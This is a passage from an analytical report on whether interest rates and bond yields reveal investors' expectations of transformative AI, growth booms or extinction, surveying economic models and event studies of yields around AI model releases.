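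The same information would be valuable to a trader if others would later learn it too. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years lowers the price of a ten-year bond that makes a single payment by 10%. Someone who had shorted $4 million of these bonds would make $400,000 once the price reflected the risk. So whether anyone has a reason to investigate the risk depends almost entirely on whether prices will adjust in time.

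### Will the others catch up in time?

Yudkowsky thinks informed investors would not correct the rate. In his comments on the essay, he agrees that someone who knew the world would end in 2030 would be right to stop saving for retirement, but he denies that she could therefore make money by betting on interest rates. Traders bet on future events because they expect to be paid when everyone can see what happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to see that they were right. He thinks traders could price in an asteroid more easily, because everyone could agree in advance that it was coming.

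Yudkowsky also says that a bond trader who has heard the warnings and bets on doom will be dead if he is right, and will be embarrassed and lose his job if he is wrong. He expects the best-informed traders to place no trades and instead take some holiday a week before the end to be with their families.

Chow and colleagues argue that this requires skeptics to believe both that AI will go from harmless to lethal almost overnight and that markets will be slow to notice what is coming. In their replies to comments, they add that every trader with an unusual opinion needs the rest of the market to agree eventually, so a general worry that it won't would rule out nearly all speculation. That is a fair answer to people who say only that the idea is too strange for traders, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who gives a reason why this bet differs from the others.

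In a comment on Jakob's post, Joel Becker finds it odd to be sure that AI is coming and equally sure that other people won't notice. An investor who has placed her bet can help others notice by telling them why she placed it. Another commenter pictured artists storming parliament and accountants out of work while traders failed to see that anything important was happening.

Becker's point is convincing if AI arrives gradually. Investors would see several years of very fast growth, mass unemployment or serious accidents, and rates could move well before the end. But some investors would need more than a short warning to find the trade attractive. One skeptic said he would rather have an even chance of being moderately wealthy for ten years than an even chance of being very rich for two, if losing the bet meant ten years of poverty.

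In the discussion of *AGI and the EMH*, a hedge fund trader who specializes in interest rates described further obstacles. He said that traders in rates markets rarely look more than a year or two ahead, even for events with a known date, such as elections or the feared computer failures of the year 2000. A war or a pandemic could ruin a ten-year bet on AI in the meantime. If speculators did push up long-term rates, he argued, borrowing would become more expensive and the economy would weaken. The Federal Reserve, which has more money than the speculators, would then cut short-term rates and, if necessary, buy bonds.

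He also said that nobody in his market talked about AI causing a huge increase in growth. A commenter called Jim went further and guessed that traders had not considered the probability of transformative AI at all. Chow and colleagues replied with two counterexamples. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected artificial general intelligence within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the expectation of superintelligence by 2047. That is a large sum for venture investment, but only about 0.6% of privately held Treasuries, and neither investor was using the money to short them.

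By 2026, ignorance was a less plausible explanation, since a Federal Reserve governor had given a speech about AI and interest rates. But investors who have heard of the possibility can still reject it, and then the amount of money on each side matters. A commenter named Rohin asked what would stop the skeptical majority of bankers and fund managers from taking the opposite side of every trade that believers made. A co-author of the essay had argued that market efficiency depends on the incentives of the best-informed traders, not on consensus. This is true when those traders can keep betting and growing richer until their view prevails. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the 2008 financial crisis, when a few traders foresaw the collapse and made fortunes but did not have enough money to move the whole market beforehand.

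A bet on AI gives informed investors little opportunity to grow their wealth. They may wait 15 years without profit, win once, and have no time to bet again. If AI arrives suddenly and kills everyone, they never win, and they can gain only by spending more beforehand, within the limits of their savings and credit. A small group of investors could then be right about the risk without moving the 30-year rate. If AI arrives gradually or brings a boom, they have a chance to profit, so a low rate is better evidence that few wealthy investors share their view.

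## Could rates stay low even if investors expected rapid growth?

A low real interest rate is evidence that investors don't expect a boom only if expecting one would raise the rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that it would, but several economists have since proposed models in which AI makes the economy much more productive while safe interest rates rise only slightly or even fall.

Most of the disagreement is about whose consumption belongs in the Euler equation. The Ramsey rule uses average consumption growth, but the rate on a bond depends on the growth expected by the people who buy and sell bonds for their own consumption. AI could raise average consumption a lot without raising theirs.

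### Workers who can only buy bonds

In the baseline case of Caleb Maresca's 2026 paper, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%. The effect on yields is small but negative at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

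In this model, AI automates most human labour, which hurts people who live on wages. Maresca, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* (2026), explains that workers without access to risky investments such as shares save more to protect their purchasing power, which drives down the safe rate. Andrews and Farboodi mention the model as one possible reason why bond yields fell around AI releases. They describe the same effect as a shift of wealth towards households with risky assets, while the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

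Suppose output grows by 11% next year, workers and owners of capital start with equal consumption, and workers expect theirs to fall by 1%. The owners' consumption must then rise by 23%. With time preference at 1% and γ = 1, workers would lend at rates as low as 0%, and owners would borrow at rates as high as 24%.

Both groups would gain from a loan at any interest rate between those two, so inequality alone can't explain a low rate. If the groups could lend to each other freely and nobody faced any risk, they would keep lending until everyone's consumption grew by 11%. The rate would then be about 12%, the same as the Ramsey rule gives for average growth.

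So something must stop the owners from borrowing. Perhaps nobody will lend them more, or their wealth is already so risky that they don't want more debt. The large equity premium in Maresca's model suggests that risk is important there, because anyone who could borrow at 0% and expect to earn 20% on shares would do so unless the shares might also lose a great deal.

One explanation of low rates that doesn't involve AI relies on similar behaviour. Donaldson, Kim and Mehra argue in *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline in the Real Interest Rate* that rising inequality makes stockholders' consumption more volatile and workers' wages less stable. Both groups then want more safe bonds, and real returns fall because the supply of bonds hasn't changed.

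### A small chance of losing out

Even a small chance of losing out to AI could lower the safe interest rate. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) uses this risk to explain the price of AI shares, but the same assumptions can be applied to a bond. In the model, a typical household faces a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. Output rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so its consumption falls by 25%. The household can't fully insure itself, because much of the gain goes to the founders of private companies and to firms that don't exist yet.

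(AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen's preface acknowledges an error in one proposition, which concerns whether households would block AI development and does not affect the pricing of assets.)

Chen sets γ at 4. The table shows how much a 1% yearly chance of each event would change the one-year safe rate, calculated from the Euler equation with the paper's preferences.

| Event | Household's consumption | Change in the safe rate |
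|---|---|---|
| Output rises 50% and everyone shares equally | +50% | +0.9 points |
| Output rises 50% and the household's share halves | −25% | −2.4 points |
| Output rises tenfold and the household's share falls by 95% | −50% | −14.7 points |
| The same, but the government taxes the winners at 30% | +250% | +1.1 points |
| Extinction | none | +1.1 points |

The tenfold boom lowers the rate far more than the 50% boom because it leaves the household poorer. In the fourth row, also from one of Chen's examples, the government wastes 27% of the tax it collects, and the household still ends up with 3.5 times its old consumption. Bond investors' views on AI and growth could therefore affect rates less than their views on whether governments would share the gains.

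These effects are large partly because γ is high. At γ = 1, the 25% loss lowers the rate by only about a third of a percentage point.

Uncertainty can hold rates down even if nobody loses. Wachter and Wachter model an economy in which AI has taken over almost all production and further productivity booms arrive at random. The safe rate rises in every case they report, but it rises less when investors are more averse to risk: about two percentage points with risk aversion at 1, half a point at 3, and less than a tenth of a point at 6.

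### Saving by the rich

The people who gain from AI might push rates down too, if they save most of what they gain. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which workers own no assets and owners of capital enjoy wealth for its own sake. Once the economy has settled down, the real rate is

r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy having it. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth triples, the rate falls to 1%. AI takes over tasks that workers used to do, so more income goes to the owners, who save more as they get richer.

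There is good evidence that the rich save a larger share of their income. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* reports that the top 10% of American earners in each age group save 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than everyone else. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) finds that saving by the top 1% has surged since the 1980s and become a major source of demand for safe assets.

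But Caballero's low rate comes after the boom, because the formula above describes an economy in which consumption has stopped growing. During the boom, faster consumption growth raises the rate one for one, as in the Ramsey rule with γ = 1, and the rush to build AI capital raises it further. A 30-year bond would cover both periods, so its yield could rise or fall.

The boom also requires investors to overestimate the returns on AI at first. They must build enough capital that the economy can sustain the larger stock after they discover their mistake. If they discover it too soon, the economy returns to where it started. Caballero's figures are illustrative, not estimates of how far rates would fall.

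### Safer government debt

The models so far describe loans that are certain to be repaid, but US government bonds carry some risk. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that faster growth would make these bonds safer. Future budget surpluses back the bonds, and tax revenue responds to growth much more than spending does. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, spending falls by only about eight cents.

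They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of the debt. They put the resulting fall in ordinary Treasury yields at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. The 4% gain is consistent with the first figure if the debt has an average duration of about six years, and with the second if it is four.

This calculation explains a fall in ordinary yields better than a fall in real rates. It assumes that the real interest rate eventually rises roughly one for one with productivity growth. Of the 101-basis-point fall in yields, 39 come from lower expected inflation, which would not lower the yield on an inflation-linked bond. Another 44 come from a smaller premium for holding long bonds, and 17 from the extra value investors place on safe assets that are easy to sell.

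Wachter and Wachter make a similar point about default risk. If AI raised growth by two percentage points and deficits stayed the same, government debt as a share of the economy would be about 45% lower after 30 years than without AI. Investors would then demand less compensation for the risk of default, so the yield on a government bond could fall even though the rate on a perfectly safe loan had risen.

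This effect has limits. Once investors regard a bond as perfectly safe, more growth can't make it any safer, so the effect could keep rates low if investors expected a modest boom, but hardly if they expected an explosive one. Congress might also give away the extra revenue, as it did when the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. The rules of thumb also describe ordinary growth, in which wages rise. If AI shifted income from workers to owners, a tax system that relies heavily on wages might collect much less than those rules imply.

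### Better televisions and richer neighbours

Others argue that bondholders will be richer but that money will not matter less to them. Nicholas Decker, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, gives the example of televisions, which have become cheaper and much better. If AI mainly improves goods without changing their prices, a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future than it does today. Decker concludes that people would then save more, and that falling interest rates could be a sign that advanced AI is coming.

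Whether that follows depends on γ. Suppose one new television is as good as four old ones, and everything else improves by the same factor. For someone whose spending hasn't changed, the marginal utility of a dollar is multiplied by 4^(1−γ). It doubles if γ is 0.5, stays the same if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. An extra dollar buys better goods than before, but people benefit less from any given improvement because what they already have is better too. In this simple case, Decker is right only if γ is below 1.

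Philip Trammell's model, in which a boom keeps bringing new goods, is harder to dismiss. The richest people in 1900 could not buy antibiotics. If AI makes it possible to buy extra decades of healthy life, even billionaires might feel short of money and see no reason to save less.

Over the past few decades, real rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth, even though many new goods appeared. So new goods have not cancelled the usual effect of expected growth on rates so far, but AI might introduce them much faster.

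The other exception that Chow and colleagues allow, in which people care only about how their consumption differs from the average, disappears if that assumption changes slightly. Suppose that people instead care about how far their consumption exceeds nine tenths of the average. For someone with average consumption, the excess is a tenth of what they consume. If everyone's consumption grows at 30% a year, so does that tenth, and marginal utility falls as fast as in the standard model. Expected growth also still raises rates if people judge their consumption against their own past.

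### The race to build AI and to own it

Borrowing to build data centres also pushes rates up, and spending on them has grown fast. Wachter and Wachter calculate that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, most of it now for AI, rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, or about 14% of all private fixed investment in the United States.

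That is still only 2% to 3% of the $25 trillion to $33 trillion the world saves each year, by Jakob's estimate. Other companies have also been investing less in equipment, so total demand for savings has risen by less than AI investment has. But if growth expectations kept rising, investment could have a much bigger effect on rates.

Households might also race to own AI, which could raise rates far more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will replace all human workers and that each household's share of AI labour will depend on its wealth when this happens. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. Productivity then grows by 30% a year.

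The table shows interest rates in the first year of the model under two sets of timelines, one from Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Timelines | How households share AI labour | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Equally | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | In proportion to wealth | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | Equally | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | In proportion to wealth | 16.3% | 12.5% |

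With equal sharing, the model matches the no-extinction version of Chow and colleagues' model. Rates are much higher with competition for wealth, even though households start by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. This saving gives no household an advantage over the others, because they all save the same amount.

More saving doesn't lower interest rates here, as it usually would, because a machine gives its owner a claim on AI labour and a bond doesn't. If a machine earns 3% a year and the prospect of extra AI labour is worth another 7%, nobody would lend at less than 10%, because buying the machine would be better.

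The result depends on that difference between bonds and machines. If bonds also counted as wealth when households divided up the AI labour, they would bring the same bonus as machines. The interest rate would then match the return on ordinary capital, which falls as households accumulate more capital.

### Why Maresca's two models disagree

People want badly to save in both of Maresca's models, but the models differ in which assets they can buy. In the 2025 model, every household can own capital, so bonds have to offer a high return to attract anyone. In the 2026 model, many workers can't buy risky assets, so they accept a very low return on bonds. Households in the 2025 model are also identical, so none can fall behind the others.

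Blockworks reports that Maresca doesn't think the second paper refutes the first, and writes that they "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is wide enough to make it hard to infer a forecast from bond yields. A 30-year real rate of about 3% is strong evidence under the 2025 model that investors don't expect transformative AI on either set of timelines, but hardly any evidence of this under the 2026 model.

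The truth is probably between the two. Pension funds, banks and wealthy families own many bonds, and most of them can also buy shares. But many workers have little wealth, and even investors who can buy shares can't buy them in companies that don't exist yet.

### Would explosive growth swamp everything else?

In reply to models of this kind, Chow and colleagues argue that wealthy people set asset prices, so what matters is whether the wealthy themselves expect to be richer. They also argue that growth of 30% a year would outweigh any other influence on rates.

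The first reply is partly convincing. High-income households account for 30% to 40% of private saving in the United States, according to Harvard Magazine. If they expected a boom and wanted to spend more now, they could sell their bonds without having to borrow. Frightened workers would then have to buy a large part of a bond market worth many trillions of dollars to keep yields down.

But rates could stay low in one of the models in Chow and colleagues' own working paper. When people can't borrow, the rate depends on the person who most wants to save, because everyone else would rather spend and doesn't buy bonds. After a wave of automation, that person might well be a worker who fears for her job. Growth raises the rate in that model only if the saver's income rises when the economy grows, and in Maresca's 2026 model growth comes at the workers' expense.

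Wealthy investors might also hold on to safe assets such as bonds if their fortunes depend on which AI companies succeed, even though they expect to be much richer on average. So the first reply is convincing only if they are confident that they will share in the boom.

The second reply works well against effects with a natural limit, such as safer government debt. No plausible change in the risk of Treasuries could offset the 28 percentage points that 30% growth adds to the Ramsey rule's rate at γ = 1. The growth rates in Wachter and Wachter (7%) and Maresca's 2026 paper (11%) are also far below the essay's threshold.

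Rates could stay low if bondholders expected to get none of the growth. In Chen's example, a tenfold rise in output lowers the rate by almost 15 percentage points because the household's consumption still halves. Chow and colleagues concede this point in their discussion of tastes, where they write that what matters is whether AI lowers marginal utility, rather than growth as such.

### What happens to the extinction half of the argument?

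Most of these objections do not weaken the argument about extinction. The two exceptions about tastes and new goods do not affect it, as explained earlier. Neither does the point about safer government debt, because extinction would not improve the government's finances.

Models in which people fear poverty weaken the argument that expecting rapid growth would raise rates, as do models of disasters with survivors. With Chen's preferences and a 25% loss for survivors, a possible singularity raises the safe rate only if the chance that it kills everyone is above about 68%.

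Caballero's assumption about the rich weakens the argument in another way, because people who enjoy owning wealth benefit from saving even if the world ends before they can spend it. At a given level of wealth, adding an extinction hazard δ to ρ in the formula raises the long-run rate by only δ/(1 + θW). If θW is 1, a 1% yearly risk of extinction adds half a percentage point instead of a full point. If the owners' wealth then triples, the same risk adds a quarter of a point.

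Fear of extinction would also weaken the motives to build data centres and compete for AI labour, so part of its usual upward effect on rates would disappear. If borrowing to build data centres and competition for AI labour did raise rates, that would be a sign that investors expected a boom.

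## How have bond yields moved when new AI models were released?

Too many other things affect the level of real rates for it to show which of these economic models is right. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked instead at how yields change when investors learn something new about AI. In their data, yields fell around the release of impressive AI models, although they should have risen if good news about AI makes people expect a boom.

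### Thirty releases and a lot of other news

An *event study* measures how a price moves around a set of dates on which investors received similar news. A single date is weak evidence because other news also moves prices. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1 on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the banking panic gave investors a reason to buy government bonds that had nothing to do with AI. Over many dates, unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down, so the average should mostly reflect what the dates have in common.

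The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper uses 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The models come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four labs that were most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on which chatbot answers users prefer. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

The analysis covers yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it, and a second version uses 15 days on either side. The windows start before the release because news leaks. The evaluation group METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

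Windows this long overlap heavily. The 30-day windows leave only about four months of the whole period uncovered, and a simple average would count many days several times. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that treats each day's change in yield as the sum of contributions from all the releases nearby. August 6, 2025, for instance, was one trading day after Claude Opus 4.1, one trading day before GPT-5 and 20 trading days after Grok 4, so with 30-day windows the regression splits that day's change into

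Δy = α₁ + α₋₁ + α₂₀ + ε

where αⱼ is the typical change j trading days after a release (before it, if j is negative) and ε is everything else. Adding up the α's from the start of the window to the end gives the total change around a typical release. The method assumes that every release moves yields in the same way, which is unlikely, but ignoring the overlap would be worse.

The researchers use a *permutation test* to judge whether a change is larger than chance would produce. They pick 30 fake release dates at random, with the same number in each calendar year as in the real list, then rerun the regression, and repeat this 5,000 times. The *p-value* is the share of fake lists that give a more extreme result, doubled to allow for moves in either direction. It is roughly the probability of a result this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. Researchers usually call a result statistically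 significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and marginally significant if it is below 0.10.

The permutation test assumes that release dates within a year are effectively random. This assumption fails if one lab's release leads its rivals to release sooner. Andrews and Farboodi therefore add a *time-shift test*, which keeps the actual release dates and shifts the yield history relative to them by up to 199 trading days in each direction. This test allows any pattern in the releases but assumes that daily yield changes behave in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs many months of data after the last release it includes, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

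### How far yields fell

On a simple average across model releases, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of ten basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point, raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3%. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. Most of the movement began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

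Some of the new models impressed people and others disappointed them. To separate the two, Andrews and Farboodi use forecasts from the site Metaculus of when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests, including a Turing test with hostile questioners and a test of general robotic skills. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

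The table gives p-values for the total change in yields over the window. The last column corrects for *multiple testing*, since checking a dozen maturities gives a dozen chances of finding a significant result by luck. The corrected test takes the most extreme change across all maturities and both kinds of bond, and compares it with the most extreme change in each set of placebo results.

| Releases | Test | Days on either side | 10-year Treasury | 10-year TIPS | All series, corrected |
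|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 15 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.039 |
| All 30 | Permutation | 30 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 15 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 30 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | Permutation | 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.007 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | Permutation | 30 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | Time-shift | 15 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
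| Forecast moved earlier (17) | Time-shift | 30 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | Permutation | 15 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.976 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | Permutation | 30 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | Time-shift | 15 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1.000 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | Time-shift | 30 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, the evidence is fairly good over the short window and weak over the long one. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for testing two windows gives about 0.08 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

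The evidence is much stronger for the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AI sooner. Yields didn't move unusually around the other 13. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, but Andrews and Farboodi also compare the releases directly. They rank all 30 by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and test whether the rankings agree. The rankings agree over the short window, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for 10-year inflation-linked bonds (1 is perfect agreement) and a corrected p-value of 0.003 across all series. Over the long window the agreement mostly disappears, and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

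The split is less reliable for 2025 because releases came so close together. xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, so if the forecast changed over the surrounding weeks, we can't tell which model impressed the forecasters.

Another oddity is that yields fell after good news about AI progress but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and by 0.5 points around the 13. This is weak evidence for their suggestion, because the forecast was already above 95% by the autumn of 2023 and could hardly rise any further.

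### Shares, default insurance and the dollar

If investors were revising their view of the whole economy, other prices might have moved as well. Yields on corporate bonds fell much as Treasury yields did. Most other series show little:

- The S&P 500 index and the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use, mostly moved as they did around random dates, whichever way the forecast went.
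- The price of five-year *credit default swaps* on the US government, which insure the holder against a default, showed no strong pattern. That counts somewhat against the idea that AI news makes Treasuries safer.
- The dollar's exchange rate showed no strong pattern, and neither did the volume of trading in Treasuries.

The S&P 500 moved little, but some shares could still have gained relative to others. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that shares with high exposure to AI did better than shares with low exposure around the time of 29 frontier model releases.

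Andrews and Farboodi check whether their bond result depends on a few releases by dropping every possible set of one, two or three of the 17 release dates. Yields still fall around the remaining releases, though for some sets of two or three the falls are no longer statistically significant. The falls remain significant at longer maturities when they control for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. The same is true when they draw the fake dates only from days with some other event, such as Federal Reserve meetings, big technology conferences, inflation and jobs reports, or Treasury auctions.

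The direction is also the same in each year from 2023 to 2025, although the 2024 result is based on only three releases with an earlier forecast. When 14 more releases by Meta and DeepSeek are included, the pattern remains but is less significant.

These checks make it unlikely that one bank failure or one Fed meeting explains the result. A coincidence spread over many dates could still explain it, and an earlier version of the paper gives a reason to worry that it does.

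### From disbelief to belief

The September 2025 version covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024, including some by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and used the median change instead of a regression. Andrews and Farboodi tested both the direction and the size of the changes. For 30-year Treasuries over the short window, the changes leaned downwards to an unusual degree (p = 0.038), but their size was ordinary (p = 0.764). Andrews and Farboodi had expected the opposite, because a release that gives investors a lot of new information about the future should move yields more than a random day does, sometimes up and sometimes down. A small, consistent effect of AI news could explain the observed pattern, but so could chance, with only 15 dates.

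Some of the early findings have since weakened. For example, the dollar fell significantly around releases in the 2025 version but not in the larger sample.

Many readers took the 2025 result as a sign that investors don't believe in transformative AI. The blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract of Andrews and Farboodi's paper under its title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and added the answer "No". The Two Cents called lower growth expectations the "conventional interpretation" and then offered safer government debt as an alternative. Andrews and Farboodi had encouraged the pessimistic reading by suggesting, in the abstract of their first version from July 2025, that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism". They then wrote *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025) for a general audience, and called it striking that long-term yields had fallen around releases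 instead of rising.

In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought that if they found anything, it might be rising growth expectations. Farboodi mentioned the fear that AI will displace workers as one story that would fit, while stressing that they had no specific evidence for it. (The article also states that bond prices fell, when in fact they rose.)

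The July 2026 abstract instead emphasizes that investors may take the possibility of transformative effects seriously. The basic finding is the same in both years, and Andrews and Farboodi had already drawn that conclusion in 2025, alongside the more pessimistic one. Disbelief in AI doesn't explain the finding well, because someone who thinks AI will never matter much to the economy has no reason to pay more for a 30-year government bond when a new model is released. Someone who expected more from AI and was disappointed by the release might pay more, but that explanation fits the 2026 results poorly, since yields fell most clearly when forecasters thought AI had come closer.

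### What would investors have believed in 2022?

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model to turn the fall in yields into a change in beliefs. It concerns the interest rate on a loan that starts k years from now and ends h years from now. In this report's notation, and leaving out influences on growth other than AI, that rate is

f = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²(h − k)v

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, either of which would make money useless, and v is the variance of investors' beliefs about long-run growth. The last term grows with the length of the loan because a mistake about the growth rate compounds every year. More uncertainty about growth would therefore lower rates most on the longest loans, while a change in δ or g would shift all rates equally.

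They set k at ten years and apply the formula to inflation-linked bonds. Around the average release, the rates shift down together by 0.098 percentage points, with no clear tilt, so changes in uncertainty seem to explain very little. That leaves

γΔg + Δδ = −0.098

If changed beliefs about extreme outcomes explain the whole fall in yields, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of such outcomes by 0.098 percentage points per release. If changed growth expectations explain the whole fall and γ is 2, investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points per release. If both changed, investors could even have raised their growth forecast by 0.05 points per release while lowering their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.2 points.

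Added up over 30 releases, these numbers imply that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 percentage points. A probability can't go below zero, so if nothing pushed it back up, investors in late 2022 must have expected a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, starting ten years ahead. That comes to about 26% over the decade from that point. The yearly figure is close to the 3% to 4% in Ajeya Cotra's timeline for the same period. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not believe that timeline. On this reading, investors believed something like it just before ChatGPT came out, and three years of rapid AI progress then led them to abandon it.

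Interest rates in 2022 make such a high starting point hard to accept, though not impossible. At the end of that year, the implied real rate for years 11 to 30 was 1.6%. If extreme outcomes contributed 2.93 points, the rest of the formula must have added up to −1.3%. The 2023 essay's model gives 2.8% without transformative AI, so precautionary saving, or something like it, would have had to lower the rate by about four points, rather than the 1.2 needed if investors saw no chance of an extreme outcome. At γ = 2, it would have had to lower the rate by nearly six.

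A strong enough fear of economic disaster could explain the gap. By Barro's formula with γ = 3, investors would have had to see a yearly chance of slightly over 2% of losing 40% of consumption. Barro's count of twentieth-century disasters implies a chance of about 1.7% a year for all losses of 15% or more, so investors would have had to expect something considerably worse than the twentieth century, including its world wars.

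Later rates are just as hard to reconcile with a fall of 2.93 points in the rate for years 11 to 30. Such a fall would by itself lower the 30-year rate by about two points, but that rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 2.5% in February 2026. Other forces would have had to push it up by almost three points in just over three years. Government borrowing and monetary policy probably contributed, but three points is as large as the whole effect of transformative AI predicted in the 2023 essay.

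Attributing the whole fall in yields to lower expected growth is not much more plausible. At γ = 2, the 30 releases would have cut expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, from 1.8% to about 0.3%. Investors would have been expecting near-stagnation from the mid-2030s onwards while technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. At γ = 1, investors would have expected people to get steadily poorer.

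Adding up the yield changes across releases may be a mistake, since Andrews and Farboodi warned in 2025 that overlapping windows complicate the sum. The estimates also compare yield changes around releases with the average change over the same period, so investors could have steadily raised the chance they assigned to an extreme outcome between releases and lowered it a little at each one. But it would be odd for investors to become less expectant just when a lab showed them what its new model could do.

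The estimate was 0.132 points per release in July 2025, but the economists had used the wrong sample, and the corrected figure was 0.208. The current estimate, which covers twice as many releases, is 0.098. Apart from the mistaken estimate, the total across all releases has stayed at about three points.

A fall in the chance of extreme outcomes can't fully explain the movements in yields. Ordinary Treasuries with maturities of nine years and more gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, and by the price-ratio identity a change in that chance wouldn't affect the ratio. Andrews and Farboodi call the implied changes in beliefs surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. They consider the alternatives discussed in the previous section, in which yields fall because bondholders expect to miss out on the gains, because the rich save the gains, or because government debt becomes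 safer. They don't claim that they can distinguish between these explanations with their data.

### Open models and closed ones

All the models in the main 2026 sample are *closed*, meaning the labs don't publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Other labs publish theirs, so anyone can download, modify and run the model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the event study with both open and closed models.

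The sample has 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The open ones include Meta's Llama, models from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and a few from Google and OpenAI. The regression uses windows of 15 trading days on either side of each release. It estimates separate effects for open and closed releases and allows for a general trend in yields. The table shows the change in ordinary Treasury yields by the end of the window, in basis points, with p-values in parentheses.

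| Maturity | Closed releases | Open releases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 (0.07) | −4.5 (0.50) | 5.3 (0.53) |
| 5 years | −19.8 (<0.01) | +11.6 (0.13) | 31.4 (<0.01) |
| 10 years | −19.5 (<0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 (<0.01) |
| 30 years | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (<0.01) |

Long-term yields fell around closed releases, as in the original study, but rose around open ones. The difference between the two is the most robust result. Its sign stays the same when Björkegren drops pairs of releases, changes the length of the window or controls for other news, though dropping some pairs makes it statistically insignificant. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in several of these checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. The p-values are also slightly too small. In a test with fake release dates, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value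 only about 91% or 92% of the time.

The gap between open and closed releases is only 15 to 18 basis points for 30-year inflation-linked bonds. So about half of the gap in ordinary yields seems to come from expected inflation, which rose around open releases and fell around closed ones.

Open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from China, so the gap in yield movements between open and closed releases might reflect capability or country of origin rather than openness. Björkegren splits the releases by performance and by distance from the best model of the day, and splits the open ones into Chinese and non-Chinese. None of these divisions explains the gap. The direction of the Metaculus forecast doesn't explain it either, which casts some doubt on Andrews and Farboodi's strongest results, because they depend on that direction. Among closed releases alone,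 yields seemed to fall further when the forecast moved earlier, but that estimate is extremely imprecise.

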